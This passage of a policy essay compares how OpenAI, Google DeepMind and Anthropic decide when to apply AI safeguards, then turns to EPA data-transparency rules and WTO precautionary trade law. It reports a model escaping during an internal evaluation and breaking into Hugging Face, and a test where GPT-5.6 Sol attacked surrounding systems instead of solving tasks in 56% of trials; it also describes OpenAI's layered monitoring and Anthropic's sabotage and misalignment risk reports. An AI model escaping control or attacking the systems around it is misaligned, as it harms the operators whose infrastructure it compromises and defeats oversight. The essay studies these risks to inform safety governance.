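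Measurement can come too late even for a danger that OpenAI tracks. Under one definition, a model is Critical for self-improvement if, for several months, it cuts the time for a generation of AI progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks. If "several" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations of models before it could confirm that the first had crossed the threshold. thezvi makes a similar calculation and calls such a threshold "way too late". OpenAI's alternative definition, an AI research scientist better than any human, could apply sooner but is also a very high bar.

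OpenAI has since moved some way towards thezvi's position. In May 2026 it published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The document sets out three levels of risk for loss of human control, based on a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive, although OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. It also confirms that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they did but could not rule it out.

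### Astra and the August 2026 measures

OpenAI soon faced the same uncertainty at the Critical level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

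*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, gives more details and describes the test results as "preliminary evidence". The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

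OpenAI had also introduced a new monitoring system, which works in stages:

1. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. If the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system alerts staff.
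4. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the model to keep running.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it gives software tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. After the August 7 decision, it extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of the machine, which overstates it because the percentage does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. The monitoring still adds far more computing than Anthropic's latest jailbreak filter, which adds about 1%, though that filter is designed for a narrower task.

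OpenAI cites both preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, as reasons for these measures. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week training pause followed the break-in, so it may show more about how OpenAI responds to a real incident than to a worrying test result. The extra monitoring of Astra is better evidence of what the company will do before any harm occurs.

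Constantin also reports that, at the time of the break-in, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A policy that sets safeguards by capability will fail in this way whenever the developer underestimates a model.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that could run commands on the user's computer. Waiting for this confirmation would have delayed the August 7 controls by 25 days. If Astra had proved less capable, OpenAI would have lost some computing and research time by acting early. It had already restarted its large training run on August 28, under the new security rules.

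The break-in also gave OpenAI a way to measure a danger it had struggled to test. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the break-in happened and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The result is useful, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI built the test after the harm had occurred.

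In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The 2025 version did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and required OpenAI to halt development until it had worked them out. The company instead developed stricter controls while parts of Astra's training continued. On August 18 it promised to revise the framework, and in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described further rules that were still in preparation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026, so outsiders have no updated thresholds against which to check the new controls.

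### Google DeepMind's lower thresholds

Google DeepMind sets a Critical Capability Level at the point where a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. On April 17, 2026, it introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. This threshold was added in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which appears to be the current version. OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories are subjects, such as cybersecurity, while Google's levels are degrees of ability within a subject.

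| Subject | Tracked Capability Level | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives attackers with few or moderate resources enough help to create a material risk of significant harm | Gives the same attackers enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | None | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
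| Harmful manipulation | None | Can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, with severe harm (exploratory) |
| AI research and misalignment | Is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | Has made AI progress substantially faster, or can replace any Google team working to improve AI at a similar cost |

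When a model reaches either kind of level, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk before releasing the model. A Critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence shows the risk is acceptable.

The lower levels let this process start earlier. Suppose a model could help a small group carry out a chemical attack that might kill a dozen people but not thousands. With only a Critical level in its framework, Google could accept the model without fully assessing the remaining risk. The new level would probably require that assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) had already said that it applied some safeguards before a model reached a Critical level, so the change may have made less difference in practice than the framework's text suggests.

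For misalignment, Google has avoided part of OpenAI's problem with autonomy. If Google cannot rule out that a model can escape human control, it reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from its own use of the model. It does not first have to show that the model can escape. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Staff still need some way to judge how stealthy a model is.

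This rule applies to outside release and to high-risk use within Google, but not to further development. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and it is unclear whether Google would count a similar test as high-risk use.

Google also includes harmful manipulation in its framework, although it says the research is at an early stage and expects that the threshold may change substantially. OpenAI left the related danger of persuasion out of its framework. With a provisional threshold, staff at least have something to test, and critics can suggest improvements.

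When Google assesses the remaining risk, it may consider how often people have tried to misuse models with similar abilities, and a low number can justify weaker safeguards. This is sensible for an ability that many public models have had for years. But a lack of past attempts is much weaker evidence about the first model to reach a given level of ability, because nobody has had such a model to misuse.

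## Anthropic's safeguards and risks that could not be ruled out

Anthropic's early safety policy said that if the company could not show that a model was safely below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic followed this rule and added safeguards against helping people make weapons, although it had no proof that its model was dangerous enough to need them. Nine months later, the company stopped applying the rule to more expensive measures, such as pausing development.

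### Who had to prove what

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a list of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. Anthropic calls these sets AI Safety Levels and numbers them, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

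The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on tests that the company had chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough below every threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

By May 2025 the process had five steps, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out:

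1. Staff check whether a model is notably more capable than the last one they tested fully.
2. If it is, they work out the most likely ways it could cause a catastrophe and test it for the skills involved. They use a version without safety training, because an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model.
3. They write a report arguing that the model is far enough below the threshold, and estimate whether further training would change that.
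4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough.
5. If it is not, Anthropic applies the next level of safeguards and checks whether the model needs the level above that.

An inconclusive test led to more safeguards. This is nearly the reverse of a published-evidence requirement, because anyone who wanted to do without a safeguard had to supply the evidence. In a footnote, Anthropic predicted that it might spend "a substantial period" unable either to show that a model was close to a threshold or to rule out the risk.

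The rule covered only dangers for which Anthropic had set a threshold. Anthropic had promised to study cyberattacks further but had not yet decided which safeguards a given level of ability would require. OpenAI's Research Categories leave a similar gap.

### The May 2025 decision

A model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. ASL-3 then required protection against persistent attempts at misuse. It also required Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from criminals and most other thieves without state backing.

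Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, as Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite.

The new measures included constitutional classifiers and limits on how quickly data could leave the company's systems. Because model weights are very large files, these limits would make copying them take a thief much longer. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that a universal jailbreak was a more likely way for many people to misuse one.

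Anthropic published a report on why it believed its safeguards met the standard. According to Karnofsky, staff who wanted to exempt a customer or change a classifier often pointed out that they would have to explain the exemption or change in the next update. The report therefore made the safeguards somewhat auditable without citing any attacks.

More than nine months after the decision, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had tried hard to find out, including through a well-resourced randomised trial whose results he described as forthcoming.

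A trial might not settle the matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task using only the internet, and that a model doubles this to 10%. With 100 people in each group, the trial would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 435 people in each group. Even a clear result would concern a laboratory exercise rather than a weapon, and the company would probably be selling a better model by the time the result came out.

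If Anthropic had needed proof of high risk, it would have left the classifiers off for those nine months. Karnofsky believes the policy made the company's models much harder to jailbreak on these subjects, but he is "pretty uncertain" that this justified all the work.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky uses "grey zone" for the gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince most people that it is high. Within this gap, the burden of proof decides whether safeguards apply:

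| What the evidence shows | Safeguards unless someone shows the risk is low | Safeguards only if someone shows the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is low | No | No |
| Neither | Yes | No |
| The risk is high | Yes | Yes |

A published-evidence requirement delays a safety rule until the risk has been proven and the proof is public. This would work well if the time between ruling a risk out and proving it were short. In February 2026, Anthropic could still neither rule out nor prove the risk that its models would assist with weapons, and Karnofsky expected such periods of uncertainty to be long.

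The grey zone is also a problem for any policy with a single threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked on the basic idea of these policies with Karnofsky and published it in 2023. METR suggested that a company might continue past the threshold if careless rivals would not stop, but that it should then say openly that its work was no longer safe. This assumed that a company would know when it had crossed a dangerous line and could persuade others, an assumption Karnofsky now considers a mistake. A threshold at the start of the grey zone requires the company to act long before it can convince a government, while a threshold at the end means the safeguards arrive late.

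The test for acting early, *p* × *H* > *C*, suggests using several thresholds. Suppose the evidence supports any probability between 1% and 30% that a threat is real, and that each measure would prevent $10 million of harm a day if it is. The costs are also invented:

| Measure | Daily cost | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Filter a few dangerous subjects | $50,000 | 0.5% |
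| Offer the model only to vetted customers | $1 million | 10% |
| Pause development | $5 million | 50% |

Across the whole range, the filter is worthwhile and the pause is not. Restricting the model to vetted customers might or might not be worthwhile. A policy that triggered all three at the same point would introduce the pause too early or the filter too late. But the result for the pause depends heavily on the size of the harm. At $1 billion a day, a pause would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%.

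### When the next safeguard is out of reach

Once Anthropic reached its next set of thresholds, it was expected to have ASL-4 safeguards, including protection against theft by governments. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it enough to cause a similar delay.

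Presuming danger can distort the evidence. Anthropic knew that declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could badly damage its business. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he maintains that the company made no unreasonable decisions. Requiring published evidence creates the opposite temptation, to avoid collecting evidence that would support an unwanted safeguard.

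Anthropic was already having trouble with one threshold, which a model crossed if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. An earlier practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the models in use in summer 2025 and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Writing a report is a much smaller burden than pausing, so Anthropic could do it without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

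### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, withdrew the company's promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. It still recommends strict conditions for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to meeting them alone. It promised to keep protections against weapons assistance at least as strong as ASL-3.

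Three new practices replaced much of the old system:

- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic describes the main threats, its models' abilities and its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.
- **A public roadmap.** Anthropic sets itself safety goals and reports whether it has met them, but missing one does not force it to stop work.
- **Outside review.** Reviewers read a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publish their opinion. Anthropic must arrange this only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the risk.

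An early roadmap goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, a method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with its bounties for biological weapons filters between April and September. The goal is fairly specific, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

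The company also promised to delay development in two situations. One is when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model. The other is when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. But companies keep much of this information secret, and Karnofsky acknowledges that it is very hard to know how well competitors control their risks. Under these clauses, Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is uncertain, whereas uncertainty used to trigger safeguards. In April 2026 the company added a reminder that it may pause in other circumstances too, but it did not commit to doing so.

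Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 8, 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. Its page about the policy, last updated on December 2, still listed 3.4 as the current version.

### Justifying each rule or the total risk

Under a published-evidence requirement, each safety rule needs its own source. In a Risk Report, Anthropic instead has to justify the risk that remains after all its safeguards. It can therefore add a filter without first finding an attack to cite, and it has a reason to check whether the filter is running.

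The August 2026 report shows why it matters to check that a safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. This was probably less dangerous than switching the classifiers off for everyone, because contractors are a smaller group than the public. But a citation supporting the classifiers would have been just as valid while they were off, so it would not have revealed the gap.

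A Risk Report is much less useful to a student contesting a blocked homework question, because the total risk might be low with or without that block.

The August report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, general and undetected tendency towards harmful aims. Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims, based on its earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training it actually used and its tests of the models' behaviour.

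Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of the four pieces cuts the odds to a third of what they were. The odds fall to 1 to 324, or about 0.3%. Now suppose all four pieces depend on the same assumption, such as that models do not behave better when they notice a test. Together they may be worth little more than one piece, which leaves odds of about 1 to 12, or 8%. Anthropic lists models' awareness of tests among the limitations of its analysis.

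### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Karnofsky posted, replied that the rewrite was a meaningful breach of trust. He reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. Employees dismissed his argument that security against governments was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it.

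Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed revisions, and that METR's original proposal included an exception if rivals did not stop. He thinks it could sometimes be right for one company to pause alone, but that committing to it in advance was never a good idea. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had made such a commitment.

Habryka seems right about the promise. The right to revise a policy is a poor defence if employees tell outsiders to rely on that policy. Karnofsky has a good argument that the old commitment was bad, since nobody at Anthropic knew how to meet it in time. But the company could have admitted this earlier, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened.

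They also disagree about the policy's main achievement. Habryka estimated that someone could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort, which would barely slow down a person building a biological weapon, but he admitted that he had spent little time on the question. In a later bounty, Anthropic's newest filter withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, which suggests that his estimate was too low for the subjects the filter covers.

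Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports once an unwelcome conclusion no longer forced it to stop work. Some evidence supports this. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed the gap in its filters. It might have done both under the old policy, but it would have had a stronger incentive not to.

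### What METR could and could not confirm

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response, so outside review probably had some effect.

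METR published another review on October 20, 2026, of the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the risk could rise quickly as models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

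The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This case also falls in the grey zone, because their best guess was reassuring but the evidence could not confirm it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. An outsider who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, which is to its credit. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is not fully independent.

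In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra gave a more basic reason for caution about such reviews. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify or disprove. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis outsiders cannot see.

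### Acting on expected progress in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research does not require it to wait for proof. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and likely to speed up progress further.

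Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. Doubling the rate requires much more than making each researcher twice as productive, because research also depends on computing power and other things that AI may not speed up.

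On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before the announcement, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the report, the company did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report assessed a single model and the announcement was about the direction of the company's research.

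Acting on a forecast avoids some of the delay in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, which relies on several months of observed acceleration. The announcement may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, the announcement was at least 118 days late.

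Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could encourage the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

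Crossing the threshold now has much milder consequences than it once did. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration would have required security against theft by governments, which Karnofsky believed would have forced a pause or slowdown. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans measures such as ambitious security research and thorough logging of its AI development, with no automatic pause. It is unclear whether outside review is now compulsory, because the requirement depends on a Risk Report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision on models it had not yet built.

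## Public-data rules and provisional measures in regulation

Regulators dealt with confidential and incomplete evidence long before AI companies did. In January 2021, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule that gave less weight to important studies whose data outside experts could not reanalyse. World Trade Organization (WTO) law on food, animal and plant health takes nearly the opposite approach. A government may restrict imports before the evidence is adequate, but it must then look for better evidence and review the restriction.

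### The Six Cities study

Much of the argument about EPA's rule concerned one study of air pollution. In the mid-1970s, Harvard researchers began enrolling 8,111 adults in six US cities and recorded who died over the next 14 to 16 years. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported that, after allowing for smoking, weight, education and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin.

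In 1997, EPA relied partly on this study to set its first limits on fine particles, the smallest kind of soot and dust. Industry groups and members of Congress wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Removing names would not have been enough to protect them, because an obituary usually gives a person's town, age and date of death. Anyone with those three details could probably pick out that person's record in the data and see their medical and smoking history.

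Harvard instead gave the data, under confidentiality terms, to the Health Effects Institute, which receives money from both EPA and carmakers. The institute's independent team checked the records, found minor errors and tried other statistical models. In 2000, it reported a difference of 28%, almost the same as the original figure.

If the EPA had been required to wait for this check, it would have set the limits at least three years later. The practical delay might have been shorter, because lawsuits held up the 1997 limits anyway.

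### How EPA's rule worked

EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021) covered dose-response data, which relate the amount of a pollutant to the harm it causes. When preparing a major regulation or scientific assessment, EPA staff were to take four steps:

1. Collect the relevant studies and judge their quality.
2. Identify the "pivotal science", meaning the dose-response studies that drive the regulation's requirements or calculations.
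3. Check whether independent experts could obtain the data behind those studies and reanalyse them.
4. Give greater consideration to the studies that passed this check and lesser consideration to the rest, with a short explanation.

Confidential data also met the public-data requirement if qualified experts could use it under restricted access, for example in a secure data centre.

EPA did not specify how much less weight "lesser consideration" meant. It listed nine factors for staff to consider, including the study's quality, how much other evidence supported it and how sensitive the conclusions were to it. Suppose a study based on confidential data supports a pollution limit of 8 units and one based on public data supports a limit of 12. Weighting them equally would give a limit of 10. If the confidential study counts for only a quarter of the total, the limit rises to 11. Real assessments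 are not simple averages, but the rule could have loosened a limit in a similar way without excluding any study.

The head of EPA could exempt a study for any of five reasons:

- technical or other barriers made it infeasible to share the data;
- researchers had completed or updated the data before January 6, 2021;
- sharing the data would conflict with laws on privacy, business secrets or national security;
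- a third party had already validated the data by reanalysing them;
- the nine factors justified giving the study full consideration.

These exemptions could have covered most important health studies, but a political appointee had to approve each one. People who commented on the drafts worried about bias and a lack of scientific expertise. EPA kept the arrangement and required a written reason for each exemption.

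The Six Cities study would have qualified for an exemption because of its age and the 2000 reanalysis. A new study like it would have had neither advantage. The researchers could have asked for a privacy exemption, but they could not have known during the research whether they would get one.

Earlier drafts were much stricter. EPA's 2018 proposal would have ruled out pivotal studies whose data were not public, unless the head of the agency made an exception. In 2019, when EPA was preparing a revised draft, the heads of six major journals or journal families warned that it could sideline older research on air quality and asthma, and wrote, "That would be a catastrophe," according to The Scientist's *EPA Plans Modifications to Controversial Transparency Proposal*. Their criticism applies less to the final rule, which excluded no study outright.

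The published Six Cities paper would count as a source under a published-evidence requirement. EPA's rule also required that experts have access to a study's data, but the agency would give less weight to a study that didn't meet this standard rather than exclude it.

### What reanalysis can and cannot show

EPA argued that peer review is no substitute for access to data, since reviewers do not usually reanalyse a study's results. Journals' own data-sharing rules had not solved the problem. EPA cited researchers who tried to obtain the data and code for 204 articles published in *Science* after the journal began requiring authors to share both. The researchers obtained them for 44% of the articles.

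A good argument for wider access is that someone with the data can find coding errors and check whether the result depends on one debatable choice of statistical model, as happened in the Six Cities reanalysis.

But a reanalysis uses the same people and pollution measurements as the original study. If the participants were unusual or the monitors were in the wrong places, it will probably reproduce the mistake. Some commenters therefore told EPA that similar results from separate studies were more informative. In 1995, for example, a study of about 550,000 adults in 151 US metropolitan areas also linked fine particles to higher death rates, although the difference was smaller, at 17%. This gave the Six Cities result independent support, which reanalyzing Harvard's data could not provide. EPA agreed that such studies were useful but still wanted access to the data behind each pivotal study.

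Data from small studies are the hardest to share because the participants are the easiest to identify. These studies may also be the only evidence about people with unusual exposures or health problems, so the rule could have given the least weight to research on the people most at risk, even if the researchers did nothing wrong.

Restricted access would solve some of this, but someone has to build the secure system, vet its users and pay for it. EPA did not require anyone to do that, which is partly why it expected the rule to cost little.

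The drafts could also have favoured industry. Commenters pointed out that a company's pesticide study might count as public because anyone could request it under freedom-of-information law. But EPA's median response time for requests it had agreed to expedite was 493 days, far longer than the usual period for public comment. EPA accepted the point and changed the definition so that data would count as publicly available only if people could get them on the day it published the proposed regulation.

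### Why the court threw the rule out

EPA published the rule on January 6, 2021, two weeks before a change of president, and made it effective the same day. The agency relied only on its "housekeeping" authority, a power to organise its internal affairs. The Environmental Defense Fund and two Montana groups sued.

In its *Order* of January 27, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) found that the rule was substantive because it limited which evidence EPA could fully consider in future regulations. EPA should therefore have waited at least 30 days before putting it into force. EPA had claimed an urgent need to protect confidence in its decisions, but Judge Brian Morris noted that the agency had taken more than two and a half years to write the rule.

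Housekeeping authority does not extend to substantive rules, so the finding left the rule without a legal basis. EPA, by then under President Biden, asked the court to cancel the rule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) did so on February 1, 26 days after publication. The rule applied only to regulations proposed after January 6, so it probably never changed any of them.

The court did not decide whether giving less weight to confidential data was good policy, though Morris cited a 2002 appeals court decision that called it "impractical and unnecessary" to make agencies obtain and publicise the data behind every study they use. Morris also seems to have read the rule too strictly. The order states that EPA could not consider some studies at all without an exemption, but the rule allowed EPA to consider them with less weight.

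A rule about how to weigh evidence can also reduce the amount of evidence researchers produce. In this case, scientists whose data could not be shared said they would have to rewrite grant applications and redesign studies. A former official of the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of this research, added that work unlikely to influence EPA was unlikely to get funding.

### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

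President Trump returned to the subject on May 23, 2025, with an executive order covering all federal agencies, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It lists nine criteria for good science, including reproducibility, transparency and openness about error. It also requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings where law and privacy allow.

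The order treats confidential studies less strictly than the 2021 rule did. Agencies have to publish information only if they possess it, so they need not publish records held by a university. Data transparency is one of several factors for judging a study, along with its design, relevance and peer review, and a study does not automatically lose weight for lacking it.

The order goes further in other ways. Agencies must review their actions from the Biden years for consistency with it. They should also rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent. As an example of the problem, the order cites a fisheries agency that used a worst-case forecast for the North Atlantic right whale, though the agency thought the forecast was very likely wrong. A court overturned the resulting opinion, which could have seriously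 damaged Maine's lobster industry. The example is a fair warning against acting on a threat model that its own developers doubt.

Under the order, a senior appointee in each agency handles alleged violations. The *Environmental Justice Tracker*, from Harvard law school's environmental policy programme (EELP), points out that this puts political appointees in charge of overseeing research. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the order in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. Frey (2025) criticises it in *How Trump's 'gold standard' politicizes federal science* and links it to the 2021 rule, which he says kept EPA from using some of the best available science. That overstates the effect of a rule that lasted 26 days, though the claim might have become true if the rule had survived.

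So far, the order's effects are more visible in agency reporting than in pollution limits. White House guidance from June 2025 requires annual progress reports. The EPA published its first in January, with examples of how it meets the criteria (EPA, 2026), and another in September (EPA, 2026). These examples come from the agency itself, so they are weak evidence that it now makes better decisions.

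EPA has tried to weaken its policy on fine particles, but mostly on grounds other than access to data. It asked an appeals court to cancel a tighter limit from 2024, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and ignored costs. The court refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

EPA also announced in January 2026 that it had stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Its head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress in May that the agency was working on a new figure, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). The order's emphasis on uncertainty may have encouraged EPA to stop valuing these benefits, but the agency could have done so without the order.

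### Acting first under Article 5.7

WTO members normally need sufficient scientific evidence for a measure that protects people, animals or plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Without this condition, a government could easily invent a health risk to protect its farmers from foreign competition. Article 5.7 of the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures covers cases where the evidence is not yet sufficient.

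In a 1999 dispute over fruit, the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, drew four conditions from the article:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure accordingly within a reasonable period of time.

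A measure has to meet all four, and failing one is enough to lose the protection of Article 5.7.

In a 2003 case about fire blight, a disease of apple and pear trees, the Appellate Body held that evidence is "insufficient" under Article 5.7 when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Uncertainty alone is not enough. Japan argued that doubts remained about whether imported apples could spread the disease, but scientists had studied it for some 200 years and the evidence was good enough to assess the risk, so Japan could not use Article 5.7. In 2008 the Appellate Body added that new research can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient.

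The second condition keeps a government from acting on pure speculation. The available information must have a rational connection to the measure. It can come from international organisations or other countries' rules, and it need not be public. A reasoned threat model supported by some facts might therefore be enough at first, though the government would still have to defend it before a WTO panel if another member complained.

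Under EPA's 2021 rule, researchers had to make missing data available for their work to count fully, whereas Article 5.7 makes the government that adopted the measure responsible for finding the missing evidence.

### Japan's fruit tests

The 1999 dispute concerned the codling moth, a fruit pest that Japan did not have and wanted to keep out. Japan banned several kinds of fruit from countries with the moth, unless the exporter could show that a treatment, usually fumigation with methyl bromide, killed it. Exporters had to repeat the tests before Japan would accept another variety of the same fruit, such as a different variety of apple.

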